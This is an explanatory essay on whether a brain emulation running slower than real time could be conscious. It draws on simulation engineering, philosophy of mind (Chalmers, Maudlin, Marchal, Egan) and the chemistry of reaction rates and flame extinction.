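# Whether a Simulated Mind That Runs Slower Than Real Time Can Be Conscious

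## What does it mean to run a simulated mind slowly?

A brain simulation is a computer program that calculates, moment by moment, what the cells of a brain would do. When the model is large or detailed, the simulation usually runs slower than the brain, and may take minutes or hours to work through one second of brain activity. If such a program were good enough to amount to a mind, it would raise the philosophical questions of whether that mind could be conscious and whether its speed matters. These are partly questions in physics too, because the answers depend on what sets the pace of the processes in a brain.

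One side holds that the simulated person could not notice the slowness, because their thoughts and every clock in the simulation slow down together. The other side holds that brain processes depend on timing, so slowing them down destroys them, just as a fire that gets too cold goes out instead of burning more slowly.

### Consciousness and computation

"Consciousness" has several meanings, and here it means phenomenal consciousness. A system is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of the feeling of a scraped knee, the visual experience of colour and the taste of chocolate. This is different from being intelligent or talkative, so even if a simulated person could discuss chocolate sensibly, it would remain an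 open question whether they had ever tasted anything.

Computational functionalism is the view that the right organisation of computational states is enough for consciousness, whether neurons or transistors carry it out. "Organisation" means, roughly, which states a system can be in and which state follows from which. Campero and colleagues call the view popular but warn that nobody has settled exactly what "computational organisation" covers. They discuss fourteen objections to the view or to the prospect of consciousness in digital machines. Some critics think, for example, that consciousness needs living cells, or that it depends on a machine's physical wiring rather than its program.

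Critics who think consciousness needs living cells have little reason to care about speed, because on their view a computer simulation lacks consciousness at any pace. Speed matters only to someone who grants that a simulation running as fast as a brain could be conscious. The fair comparison is between two runs of the same program with the same starting state and inputs, one at the brain's pace and the other far slower. The question is whether the slow run could lack an experience that the fast run has.

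Functionalism alone does not settle whether a simulated mind's speed matters to its consciousness. Standard models of digital computation identify a computation by its steps, not by how long each step takes, which may suggest that a functionalist has to treat speed as irrelevant. But Campero and colleagues list "Physical Time matters" as a challenge to the letter of functionalism, not to its spirit. Someone could include timing in the definition of the right organisation and still believe that a digital computer of suitable speed could be conscious. Much therefore depends on whether there is any reason to include it.

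### How a brain simulation runs

Neurons are cells that send one another brief electrical pulses, called spikes, across junctions called synapses. A simulation stores numbers such as the voltage across each neuron's membrane and the strength and delay of each synapse. The modeller chooses how much detail to include. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes models ranging from simple integrate-and-fire units, which add up their inputs and emit a spike when the voltage crosses a threshold, to detailed Hodgkin–Huxley models, which track the channels that let ions through the membrane.

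They also distinguish simulation from emulation. A simulation, in their strict sense, matches a system's outputs by any means, whereas an emulation also reproduces the internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a mere simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which could imitate the writer's style and opinions without copying anything that happened in the writer's brain. The slow mind in question would have to be an emulation, although people ordinarily use "simulation" for both.

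The program runs in steps, each of which updates the whole simulated state once. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that programs of this kind repeat. Each processor updates its own neurons and records which of them spike. The processors then exchange lists of these spikes. Each spike goes to its target neurons, where it takes effect after the delay of the connecting synapse.

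A single neuron shows what an update involves. Left without input, a simple integrate-and-fire neuron drifts back to its resting voltage, and the program can approximate the drift with this rule:

new voltage = old voltage − (h ÷ τ) × (old voltage − resting voltage)

Here h is the length of the step and τ is a constant that describes how quickly the membrane leaks. If h is 0.1 milliseconds (ms) and τ is 10 ms, the voltage loses one hundredth of its remaining distance from rest at every step, and after 100 steps it has lost about 63 per cent of the original distance. Those 100 steps represent 10 ms of simulated time, so the simulated membrane leaks at the intended rate. The rule does not include the time the computer takes to run the steps.

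### Simulated time and wall time

Simulated time is the time variable inside the simulation, and the simulated brain's own rates, such as the 10 ms of the leaking membrane, are rates in simulated time. Wall time is the time shown by a clock beside the computer. The slowdown factor, which engineers call the real-time factor, is wall time divided by the simulated time it produces. At a factor of 1,000, one simulated second takes 1,000 seconds of wall time. At a factor of 1, the program keeps pace with a living brain, and below 1 it runs faster.

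Suppose each step covers 0.1 ms of simulated time and the computer needs 1 second to calculate it. One simulated second contains 10,000 steps, so it takes 10,000 seconds of real time, or about 2 hours and 47 minutes. The slowdown factor is 10,000. A spike that lasts 1 ms in the simulated brain takes 10 seconds to compute, and a simulated day would take a little over 27 years.

The length of the steps is separate from the slowness. If a programmer halves the steps to 0.05 ms for accuracy, and each still takes 1 second to calculate, the factor rises to 20,000, but the simulated brain behaves much as before. Longer steps make the run faster but less accurate. For example, engineers designed SpiNNaker, a computer built for brain models, around steps of 1 ms. Schöfmann and colleagues recount that researchers who wanted steps of 0.1 ms for a standard model of a patch of cortex at first had to run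 it 20 times slower than real time, and that a later team reached real time only by redistributing the work in a way that suited that one model.

Events inside the machine need not happen in the same order as in the simulated brain. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a program for supercomputers that sends some spikes across the machine's network early, while it has spare capacity, and holds them until the step at which they are due. A spike sent before another may therefore take effect after it. This does not change the simulated brain's history, because the program orders that history by step number.

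### Three ways of being slow

A simulated mind can run 10,000 times slower than real time in more than one way, and the differences may matter to someone who thinks consciousness depends on timing.

In the simplest case, the computer works steadily but takes longer over every step, such as a full second to simulate 0.1 ms. The philosopher Derek Shiller imagines a more extreme case, a computer whose clock ticks once every thousand years and which sits motionless between ticks. He asks whether its experiences would come and go with the ticks.

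A computer can also run a simulation slowly by calculating each step quickly and pausing before the next. If it finishes each step in 1 ms and then idles for 999 ms, a simulated second again takes 10,000 seconds. Shiller considers a single long pause, in which somebody stops a computation midway through an experience and leaves it for 1,000 years. He asks whether the experience stretches over the gap or the subject feels nothing during it. On actual hardware, a paused machine differs much less from one working on a long step than it might seem to. Schöfmann and colleagues explain that in conventional computers, the processor cores spend most of a simulation's running time waiting for data to arrive from memory. A long step on such a machine is therefore itself a series of quick operations with waits in between.

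The remaining kind of slowness is relative to something outside the simulation. If a simulated brain with a microphone runs at a slowdown factor of 32, it lives through only a tenth of a second while somebody speaks a 3.2-second sentence. Its engineers could store the sound and play it in 32 times more slowly. The simulated listener could then understand the sentence, but hearing it would take 102 seconds of wall time, and the speaker might have left. This kind of slowness disappears if the engineers also simulate the surroundings, since a simulated room advances by the same steps as the brain in it. A program can therefore have an enormous slowdown factor without lagging behind anything it interacts with.

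Engineers of real-time systems care about lag. A brake controller that calculates the right braking force a minute late has failed. Campero and colleagues cite a proposal that, in such cases, correct timing is part of the computing task itself. If being conscious were a task of that kind, a lagging simulation might fail at it. Even then, the problem would not affect the simulated brain in its simulated room unless the timing that matters is measured in real-world time.

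### How fast present simulations run

In November 2025, a team led by the Allen Institute and the University of Electro-Communications presented a simulation of a mouse's whole cortex, the outer layer of the brain. The model has nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and it treats each neuron as a branching tree of hundreds of compartments. On Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, each second of simulated activity took at most 32 seconds to compute. Anton Arkhipov, who leads the work at the Allen Institute, told GeekWire that slowdown factors in the thousands are not uncommon for simulations this detailed, even much smaller ones.

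Models with simpler neurons can be much larger. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model on the scale of a human brain, with 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons running on a cluster of 14,012 graphics processors. In tests at several firing rates, it ran between 65 and 118.8 times slower than real time. Presumably higher firing rates slowed it down because it had more spikes to deliver. If so, the slowdown factor would change during a single run as the simulated brain became more or less active. An earlier model of the human cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that holds most of its neurons, ran 578 times slower than real time. Schöfmann and colleagues simulated a much smaller circuit, the one beneath one square millimetre of cortex, at 22.7 times real-time speed, so 15 minutes of its activity take about 40 seconds to simulate.

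| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Slowdown factor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of cortex, 2026 | about 77,000 | about 300 million | 0.044 | Schöfmann and colleagues |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | nearly 10 million | 26 billion | at most 32 | GeekWire |
| Human cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 578 | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Human-scale brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 118.8 | Zanichelli and colleagues |

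The slowdown factors in the table depend on the hardware and on how much detail the modellers put into each neuron, as well as on the number of neurons, so they don't rank the models by how close each comes to a real brain. Running time alone is even less informative. Feng and colleagues ran a model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and the computation took about 2,900 seconds in their scaling tests, but finding the slowdown factor requires dividing that time by the simulated time it covered.

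Nobody claims that any of these simulations is conscious. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), the press release on the mouse cortex, lists understanding consciousness among the model's uses, but a model can help researchers study consciousness without being conscious. Arkhipov stressed to GeekWire that a model can run on a supercomputer and still be unfinished or wrong about the brain. His team's model has crude sensory input and leaves out the brain's ability to rewire itself. It also leaves out the effects of neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons respond. Zanichelli and colleagues set questions of consciousness aside.

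The slow conscious mind is thus hypothetical, and it could be far slower than anything in the table. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) reports an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson, who was writing a book about a future society of emulated people. Running an emulation at half speed halves the cost of computing but saves nothing on memory, so slowing it further stops being worthwhile once memory is the main expense. Hanson used computer hardware prices to estimate that the slowest emulations would run at between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed, with a middle guess of one ten-billionth. The estimate is very rough. At the middle value, one simulated second would take about 317 years, and an emulated person who had been running since the beginning of the universe would have lived through about a year.

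## Why might speed make no difference to a simulated mind?

The main argument that speed makes no difference begins by showing that a person who ran as slowly as Hanson's slowest emulations would not find the world sluggish, because they would think, say and remember exactly what they would have at full speed. Concluding that they would also have the same experiences requires a further premise, and most of the dispute is about that premise.

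### The argument from the update rule

Write s(n) for the complete state of the simulation after n steps, including every membrane voltage, every synapse and everything in the simulated room. The program applies a fixed rule, F, which takes one state and gives the next:

s(n+1) = F(s(n))

F does not take wall-clock time as an input. Neither does the earlier rule for a leaking membrane, which is a small part of such an F.

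Suppose two computers start this program from the same state, s(0), and each step simulates 0.1 ms. One computes a step in 0.1 ms, which keeps pace with a living brain, and the other takes a second. Both apply F to s(0) and get the same s(1), then apply F to s(1) and get the same s(2), and so on. A simulated minute contains 600,000 steps, which take the fast computer a minute and the slow one almost a week, but both computers hold the same numbers at the end of it.

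Everything the simulated person could use to detect the slowdown is in those numbers. The clock on the simulated wall has advanced by 60 seconds in both runs. If the person was counting their pulse, they have reached the same count, and they remember the minute in the same way. They could not have remarked in the slow run alone that everything felt sluggish, because that would require a first step at which the runs differed. The states just before that step would be the same, and F always gives the same result from the same state.

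Randomness barely changes this. Programs usually generate random numbers with a formula and a stored starting value, which is part of the state, so a fast run and a slow run draw the same numbers. If the hardware supplied real noise, the runs would drift apart, but so would two runs at the same speed.

Input from outside matters more. The rule then becomes s(n+1) = F(s(n), i(n)), where i(n) is whatever arrives during step n, and the runs match only if the same input arrives at the same step. A live microphone breaks the match. Egan's science-fiction novel *Permutation City* (1994) opens with such a case. Paul Durham wakes up as a Copy, a simulation of himself whose brain model runs seventeen times slower than the original. His shower lasts twenty simulated minutes, which must take the computer 5 hours and 40 minutes, and he finds no anomalies in the droplets on his skin. He knows about the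 slowdown only because he remembers arranging it. Then a window opens onto his original's study, and he hears the original's voice as a short squeak, then as a slowed-down replay four octaves lower. The Copy can detect his slowness by listening to the world outside, but not by examining himself or his room.

### Delays that leave no trace

Bruno Marchal (2004), in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*, made a similar point with teleporters. He assumed, without arguing for it, that at some level of detail a doctor could replace all of a person's parts with digital ones without the person noticing any change in experience. He also assumed that all general-purpose digital computers can imitate one another exactly, except in how long they take.

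In Marchal's thought experiment, a machine in Brussels reads a traveller's body, destroys it and sends the description to Helsinki, where another machine rebuilds the traveller. Marchal then adds a one-year delay before the rebuilding. An outside observer's diary will record the delay, but the traveller's own diary, which is destroyed and rebuilt with the traveller, will contain no record of it. The traveller could learn of the delay only from an external clue, so Marchal gives the booth no window.

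Marchal then imagines sending the description to both Washington and Moscow. The traveller cannot predict in which city they will find themselves, and Marchal suggests giving each a probability of one half. He argues that delaying the rebuilding in one city should not change those odds, because the traveller who arrives late cannot feel the wait. Finally, he replaces the physical rebuilding with a computer simulation of the traveller and the city, and claims that all the earlier results still hold. Marchal uses these steps to argue for a much larger conclusion, that physics follows from the psychology of machines, but one can accept his claims about delays without accepting that conclusion.

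However, a single delay is a weaker case than a slow run. Marchal's traveller runs at normal speed before and after the year's delay and not at all during it, so someone who thinks consciousness needs a minimum pace can agree that the traveller misses nothing. Turning the delay into a slow run requires a wait after every step, and the critic may then object that no stretch of normal running lasts long enough to contain an experience.

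### From the same states to the same experience

Later in Egan's novel, Durham's experiments on his Copy become stranger. In one, the computer skips ahead ten seconds and then computes the states in between in reverse order. In *The Dust Theory*, his answers to readers' questions about the book, Egan admits that computing the later state without first computing the earlier ones would almost certainly be impossible. He also concedes that the experiments prove nothing, because the Copy's starting state completely determines its final state. The Copy would therefore give the same report afterwards however the computer did the computation.

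That concession applies to slow runs as well. If the critics are right and a simulated person loses consciousness at a slowdown factor of 10,000, the person would still remark that the coffee smells good, because F produces those words from the same states as before. A program that had never been conscious at any speed would say the same thing. The update rule therefore shows that the states and reports are the same in both runs, but it doesn't by itself show whether any experience accompanies them.

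To reach a conclusion about consciousness, the argument needs the premise that experience depends only on which states a system passes through and how each state depends on earlier ones. In *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), the philosopher Tim Maudlin stated an exact version of this premise as part of the view he was attacking. He said a computational theory must claim that, for every kind of experience, there is some program, stored data and sequence of states such that any machine that runs that program on that data through that sequence will have the experience. This includes slow machines, as Maudlin himself recognized. He imagined a computer as slow as Shiller's that also spends 999 of every 1,000 years in pieces, with its parts widely scattered. If the theory is right, such a process could last billions of years and amount to one conscious episode.

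Maudlin found this "exceedingly odd" but saw no way to turn that into a rational objection. His verdict carries some weight because he thought the theory was false and would presumably have welcomed an easy refutation. He also dismissed the intuition that windmills and beer cans can't be conscious, because he found it just as incomprehensible that electrical impulses in neurons should produce a toothache.

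Still, refuting an objection to the premise does not show that the premise is true, so it needs separate support. A functionalist who includes timing in the definition of the right organisation will say that the slow machine lacks that organisation, whatever sequence of states it passes through.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known support comes from the philosopher David Chalmers's paper *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Chalmers defends a principle of organisational invariance, which holds that if a system is conscious, then any system with the same functional organisation, described in enough detail to settle its behaviour, has the same kind of experience. He specifies a functional organisation by listing a system's components, the states each can be in, and how each component's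 state depends on previous states and on inputs, but he does not include any rates.

The principle concerns what would follow if something other than a brain had the right organisation. It doesn't imply that anything else can have it. As Mogensen explains in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the principle could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to have that organisation.

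Chalmers argues by supposing the opposite, that a silicon robot could have the same organisation as a conscious person but no experience at all. Surgeons could gradually turn the person into the robot by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that sends out the same signals in response to the same inputs. The person's behaviour would stay the same throughout, but consciousness would have to disappear at some stage, either suddenly or by degrees. If it disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron could end a whole field of experience, and Chalmers thinks such a jump is very unlikely to occur in nature.

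If consciousness faded as neurons were replaced, someone partway through the process, whom Chalmers calls Joe, might be at a basketball game, exclaiming about the players' bright red and yellow uniforms while experiencing only a tepid pink and a murky brown. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only a slight twinge. Though rational and attentive, he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Some blind patients make a similar mistake when they insist that they can see, but Chalmers replies that their ability to form beliefs is damaged, while Joe's works as well as anyone's. John Searle had suggested that a person in Joe's position might be silently horrified to hear their own voice describe a red object they could no longer see. Chalmers answers that Joe's remaining neurons could not be producing this horror, because they are doing just what they did before, when he was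 enjoying the game.

The fading argument tries to show that the robot has some experience, and Chalmers adds another to show that it has the same experience as the person. Suppose a person sees red where their silicon double sees blue. If chips replaced the person's neurons in ten stages, at least one stage would have to change the colour noticeably. The chips for that stage could sit in the person's head as a backup circuit, with a switch between them and the neurons they copy. Flipping the switch back and forth would repeatedly change the colour the person sees when looking at an apple, but they would notice nothing, because the organisation of their brain never changes. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the colour would not change at all.

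He does not claim to have proved the principle, only to have shown that denying it has implausible consequences. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, objected that if the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals from the back after the flip, it is not at all absurd that introspection should miss a real change. This seems a fair point about the switch. The experiment guarantees that the person will report no change, just as the update rule does for a slowed person, so in both cases one has to decide how far to trust a report that could not have been different.

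Even if Chalmers is right about replacement, his argument does not yet cover slowness, because his chips have to keep up with the remaining neurons. Suppose a surgeon installed a chip that ran 1,000 times too slowly. A signal that should have left after a millisecond would leave after a second. By then, a neighbouring neuron with a leak constant of 10 ms would have lost the voltage from its earlier inputs, so the late signal could not combine with them to trigger a spike. The person's behaviour and the organisation of their brain would change. Chalmers's principle therefore applies to each partly replaced brain only if the new parts work at the original speed. The procedure ends with a silicon brain that runs as fast as the original, and slowing that brain down is an additional step.

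Once chips have replaced every neuron in a brain, they no longer have to keep pace with any neurons, and slowing them all by the same factor preserves every dependency between them. On Chalmers's definition, the slow brain seems to have the same organisation. His requirement that two systems be in corresponding states "at the time in question" might raise a doubt, because a fast brain and a slow one are soon in different states at the same clock time. But he adds this requirement to deal with a sleeping twin, who has the same brain structure as someone awake but different experiences. Matching the two runs step by step deals with that case equally well.

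Chalmers also extends the argument to a much slower system. He imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people, who then take over one another's tasks until one person does all the work and keeps written records of every neuron's state. If the marks on paper preserve the causal organisation, he says, the same reasoning suggests that the system has experiences. He doesn't discuss its speed, but a clerk who spent one second on each of a hundred billion neurons would need about 3,200 years to update them all once. If each update covered 0.1 ms of brain activity, one second of experience would take about 32 million years. The clerk could not run a body at a basketball game at that pace, so at some point Chalmers must have slowed the rest of the world as well, or detached the system from it. Whether consciousness might fade during the slowing, as it was supposed to in Joe, is a separate question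 about minimum speeds.

### From a slow program to a printed book

Some people warn that if speed is irrelevant, so is almost everything else about how a computer works, and we end up attributing consciousness to a book. *Mathematical Consciousness* goes through most of the steps in this argument. It starts with a computer that takes twenty minutes to simulate ten minutes of someone's life. The delay surely makes no difference to the person inside. Then it replaces the program with a simpler one that reads the stored numbers for those ten minutes off a disk and loads them into memory in the right order, so the memory goes through the same states as before. After that, it considers a human writing the numbers down.

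A fuller version of the argument runs like this:

1. The time between steps makes no difference to a simulated mind.
2. It also makes no difference whether the machine calculates each state or looks it up in a table.
3. So a machine that merely reads the states from a table is conscious.
4. Any machine can do the reading, and the table can be in code, so the details of the reader are irrelevant.
5. So the table is enough by itself, even printed in a book that nobody opens.

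Since a conscious book is absurd, the critic concludes that the starting assumption was wrong and speed does matter. But step 2 of the argument changes more than speed. A slowed computer still does the same work, whereas a machine that looks up its states may no longer be working anything out.

Slowing a computation, unlike playing back a recording of it, preserves the dependence of each state on the one before. Suppose a machine's state is a whole number from 0 to 7, and at each step the machine multiplies the number by 3, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 8. Starting from 0, it goes to 1, then 4, then 5, then back to 0. A recording of this run is the list 0, 1, 4, 5, 0. Now suppose somebody changes the number to 6 when the machine reaches 4. A machine that applies the rule will go to 3 next, but a machine that plays the recording will go to 5, whatever the number was changed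 to. If the machine applying the rule takes a year over each step, it will still go to 3, a year later.

"Look-up table" can also mean a complete table of F, with a row for each of the eight possible states and the state that follows it. A machine that uses such a table will respond correctly to interference. It is unclear whether a complete table for a brain would support consciousness, because the machine would look up the whole brain's next state at once, while Chalmers's definition requires separate components that affect one another. Such a table could never exist, since a table for just 300 neurons, each simply on or off, would have about 10⁹⁰ rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Printing the table in a closed book would not help, because nothing would apply it to a current state to get the next one. A simulation still goes through one state after another,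 however slowly it runs.

The problem with recordings arises at full speed too. In *Time, Panpsychism, and Substrate Independence*, an alien runs a simulated world and records everything that one inhabitant, Mary, thinks, feels and does. The alien then runs the world again but saves effort by replacing Mary with the recording. Her neighbours behave exactly as they did the first time and can't tell the difference. One may well doubt that the second Mary is conscious, but speed can't be the reason, because the simulation need not have slowed down.

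Maudlin discusses an older story by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff that goes wrong at the same point. Zuboff stretches some of the connections in a brain so that it takes up more space. This delays the signals, so he cuts the connections and gives each neuron a cartridge that stimulates it when the signal would have arrived. Finally, he scatters the neurons across the universe. They keep firing in the old pattern, but the idea that they still produce an experience looks ridiculous. Maudlin replies that the cartridges had already broken the brain, because a neuron with a cartridge fires whether or not its neighbour does. Zuboff needed the cartridges only because he wanted to keep the old timing. If he had slowed every neuron to match the longer connections, he could have kept the signals.

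So one can reject step 2 and still hold that speed is irrelevant, but this position has two awkward consequences. The first is that its defender must accept the case of Chalmers's clerk: someone who worked out a simulation with pencil and paper, applying F line by line, would produce a conscious mind, although someone who turned the pages of the finished calculation would not. One commenter on *Consciousness of simulations and uploads* readily accepts this, on the grounds that the hand calculation is the same thing, only slower, and that what counts is the relations of cause and effect within it. Many people will find this nearly as hard to believe as the claim that turning the pages produces a conscious mind.

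The other is that there is no sharp line between calculating a result and looking it up. *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?* considers Hashlife, an algorithm for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Hashlife can sometimes skip huge numbers of steps, and the post argues that skipping straight to the end of a simulated universe would differ from this only in degree. Egan doubts that the method could work efficiently for a human body. But a program might well reuse some stored results and calculate others, and a functionalist will have trouble saying how much it can look up before it stops computing a mind. This problem doesn't arise for a slow run that calculates every state.

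### What a machine must do to compute

Maudlin gives the most careful account of why a recording doesn't count. He works with Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape, one location at a time. To run a program, he says, a machine must pass through the right states in order, visit the right places on the tape and make the right changes there. It must also have the right dispositions, so that if the tape had held a 1 instead of a 0, the machine would have gone into the state the program prescribes for a 1. Philosophers call facts about what would have happened counterfactuals. Maudlin sets no limit on how long any of this may take. He imagines a clockwork computer called Klara that might have to be as large as the solar system, in which case a signal would need hours to cross it.

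Klara's tape is a row of water troughs, each either full or empty. Maudlin rearranges the troughs into the order in which Klara visits them in a particular run, and where she visits a trough more than once, he uses duplicates joined by pipes. A simple arm can then make every change Klara would have made in that run by moving from left to right, filling some troughs and emptying others. But it would do the same whatever the troughs held. Maudlin thinks the arm computes nothing, or at most a trivial function that gives the same answer to every question, so anyone who believes consciousness is computational has to deny that the arm is conscious. The reply to the book argument relies on this same conclusion about recordings.

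Maudlin then raises a problem for anyone who relies on it. He puts a float in each trough and connects it by a chain to a copy of Klara stopped at the corresponding point in the program. If a trough held the wrong amount of water, its float would move and the chain would release that copy, which would take over from the arm and finish the run correctly. He calls the whole machine Olympia. Olympia has all the right dispositions and therefore runs the program. But when the troughs start out as expected, no float moves, every copy of Klara stays still, and the arm moves exactly as it did before.

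A computational theory must therefore hold that the arm is unconscious alone but conscious when surrounded by motionless machinery, though the physical activity is the same in both cases. Maudlin then imagines the chains rusting until they are too weak to release the copies. At that moment Olympia loses the right dispositions, so her toothache would have to stop, although nothing that happens during the run has changed. He concludes that running the right program can't be enough for consciousness.

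Philosophers disagree about how serious this problem is. *Conscious Computations* replies that Maudlin has confused an algorithm for computing a function with the actual computations. Bishop (2002), by contrast, argues in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that every open physical system goes through the sequence of states of any given program over any limited stretch of time, and that if this is right, no functional theory can explain experience. To resist this argument, a functionalist has to require more than a sequence of states. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* does so with an account on which a physical system must meet a very strong constraint to implement a given automaton.

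Maudlin's argument does not depend on Olympia's speed. If it works, it refutes computational theories of consciousness for fast and slow machines alike, so it gives no reason to think that a mind could exist at one speed but not another. Maudlin also leaves room for a different kind of functionalism, which considers the causes actually operating in a system as well as what would have happened in other circumstances. On that view, Olympia fails because the contents of the troughs do not cause the arm to do what it does. An ordinary computer running a brain simulation meets this requirement, because the numbers in its memory at the end of one step cause it to produce the numbers at the end of the next, whether the step takes a tenth of a millisecond or a thousand years.

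## What sets the pace of chemical and biological processes?

According to the argument from the update rule, a fast run and a slow run are the same sequence of states. Chemistry may seem to cast doubt on this, because cooling a reaction slows it down but can also stop it. A fire that is chilled enough, for example, goes out instead of burning slowly. Since brains depend on chemical reactions, perhaps a mind would also stop if it ran slowly enough.

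This objection is right about cooling a brain, but slowing a simulation has a different effect. Cooling upsets the balance between reactions because it slows some much more than others, while slowing the computer slows all the simulated reactions by the same factor.

### How temperature sets the speed of a reaction

When two molecules meet, they usually bounce apart. To react, they need enough energy to break or rearrange their bonds, and chemists call the minimum the activation energy, Ea. In 1889 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius proposed a formula for how the rate of a reaction depends on temperature:

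k = A exp(−Ea/RT)

The rate constant, k, measures how fast the reaction goes. A is roughly how often the molecules meet in an orientation that lets them react, T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273), and R is a constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin. The exponential part is roughly the fraction of meetings with enough energy to react.

Suppose the activation energy is 50 kilojoules per mole (kJ/mol). At 37 °C, about 3.8 meetings in a billion have enough energy, and at 27 °C only about 2 in a billion do. The absolute temperature has fallen by just 3 per cent, but the reaction now runs at about 52 per cent of its former rate. Biologists often express this sensitivity as Q10, the factor by which a rate rises when the temperature rises by 10 °C. Here Q10 is about 1.9. Reactions with higher activation energies are more sensitive:

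| Activation energy | Rate at 27 °C as a share of the rate at 37 °C | Q10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 kJ/mol | 68% | 1.5 |
| 50 kJ/mol | 52% | 1.9 |
| 90 kJ/mol | 31% | 3.2 |

Cooling a cell therefore changes more than its pace. Suppose a cell makes a signalling chemical by a reaction with an activation energy of 90 kJ/mol and breaks it down by one with 30 kJ/mol. The amount in the cell settles at a level set by the ratio of the two rates. After ten degrees of cooling, production falls to 31 per cent of its old rate and breakdown to 68 per cent, so the cell ends up with less than half as much of the chemical. If both rates had fallen to 31 per cent, the level would have stayed the same, although the cell would have taken about three times as long to reach it.

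Arrhenius's formula does not explain where the seconds come from, because chemists have to measure A for each reaction. A formula that Henry Eyring and others developed in 1935 goes further. Without a correction factor that is often close to 1, it is:

k = (kB T/h) exp(−ΔG/RT)

Here kB is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and h is Planck's constant, which relates energy to frequency. ΔG is the height of the energy barrier, adjusted for how many arrangements of the molecules can cross it. At 310 K, about body temperature, kB T/h is roughly 6.5 × 10¹² per second. The barrier determines how far the reaction rate falls below this value. With a barrier of 50 kJ/mol, a molecule takes about 41 microseconds to react on average. With 60 kJ/mol it takes 2 milliseconds, and with 80 kJ/mol nearly 5 seconds.

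The temperature, the energy barrier and two constants of nature are enough to determine how long a reaction takes, so it can take 2 milliseconds without a clock setting its pace.

### Why a cooled fire goes out

A fire keeps itself going because burning releases heat, which keeps the fuel hot enough to burn. In *Local Extinction of Diffusion Flames in Fires*, Lecoustre, Narayanan and colleagues calculated when this feedback fails in a flame of ethylene gas in air. One of their example flames is at 1,965 K. In their model, the reaction time is proportional to exp(15,107/T), where T is the temperature in kelvin, so cooling this flame to 1,720 K would make the reactions about three times slower. But if the hot gas radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, a common approximation, the same cooling would reduce that heat loss by only about 41 per cent. Heat production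 falls faster than heat loss, so the flame cools further and its reactions slow down again.

To predict when a flame will go out, Lecoustre and colleagues use a ratio that engineers call the Damköhler number:

Da = mixing time ÷ chemical time

The Damköhler number (Da) is the time the fuel and air take to mix divided by the time they take to react. In the model, the flame goes out when Da drops to about 1. Yang, Puri and Hamins explain in *Extinction of Inhibited, Stretched and Diluted Counterflowing Flames* that the fuel burns more and more slowly as Da falls, until the flame abruptly goes out at a critical value. Anyone who expects a slowed mind to vanish at some point is presumably imagining something similar.

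Mixing fuel and air too slowly can also put out a flame. In the model, slow mixing made the flame release heat so slowly that radiation cooled it to about 1,115 K, and it went out. When Lecoustre and colleagues left radiation out of the calculation, only mixing that was too fast could extinguish the flame. Slow burning therefore put the flame out only because its heat loss did not slow down to match.

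Now suppose that every process slows by the same factor. A flame with a mixing time of 10 milliseconds and a chemical time of 1 millisecond has a Damköhler number of 10, so it burns steadily. If both processes become 1,000 times slower, they take 10 seconds and 1 second, and the number is still 10. If heat also escapes 1,000 times more slowly, the flame stays just as hot. It flickers more slowly but does not go out. Nobody can slow a real flame this way, but this is what happens to a simulated flame when the computer runs the simulation slowly.

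### Real slow fires

Some fires burn slowly, such as those in smouldering peat bogs. In smouldering, oxygen reacts directly with the surface of a solid fuel, without a flame. *Smouldering Combustion Phenomena in Science and Technology* (Rein, 2009) gives typical peak temperatures of 500 to 700 °C, compared with 1,500 to 1,800 °C for flames. Smouldering spreads at 10 to 30 millimetres an hour, about a hundred times more slowly than flames usually do, and some underground coal fires have burned for centuries. These fires can last because the porous fuel lets in air and holds in heat. A fire that releases heat slowly can therefore keep burning if it also loses heat slowly.

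Still, smouldering differs from flaming in more than speed. Flames burn in the gas around the fuel, whereas smouldering happens on the surface of the solid. Flames typically give off about ten times as much carbon dioxide as carbon monoxide, but smouldering gives off roughly equal amounts because the fuel burns incompletely. A film of smouldering peat played a hundred times faster would not look like a flame, whereas a recording of a slow flame simulation's output, sped up by the slowdown factor, would look exactly like the same simulation running at full speed.

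Cooling a nervous system slows its processes by different amounts. Experiments on cooled nervous systems can show the effects of this uneven slowing, but the effects may be different when every process slows by the same factor.

### Temperature inside a simulation

In a detailed brain simulation, temperature is a number in the program. If the simulated brain is at 37 °C, it stays at 37 °C however slowly the computer runs. The rate constants are also numbers, defined per second of simulated time.

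Suppose a simulated protein in a neuron's membrane changes shape an average of 500 times per simulated second, about the rate that Eyring's formula gives for a barrier of 60 kJ/mol. If each step covers 0.1 ms, the program gives the protein about a 5 per cent chance of changing shape at each step. That chance is the same whether the computer takes a microsecond or a year to compute the step. Most modellers would enter a rate measured in real neurons. A far more detailed program might calculate the rate from the barrier, the temperature and Planck's constant. Those quantities would then set the pace of the simulated chemistry, as they do in nature, but that pace would still be measured in simulated seconds.

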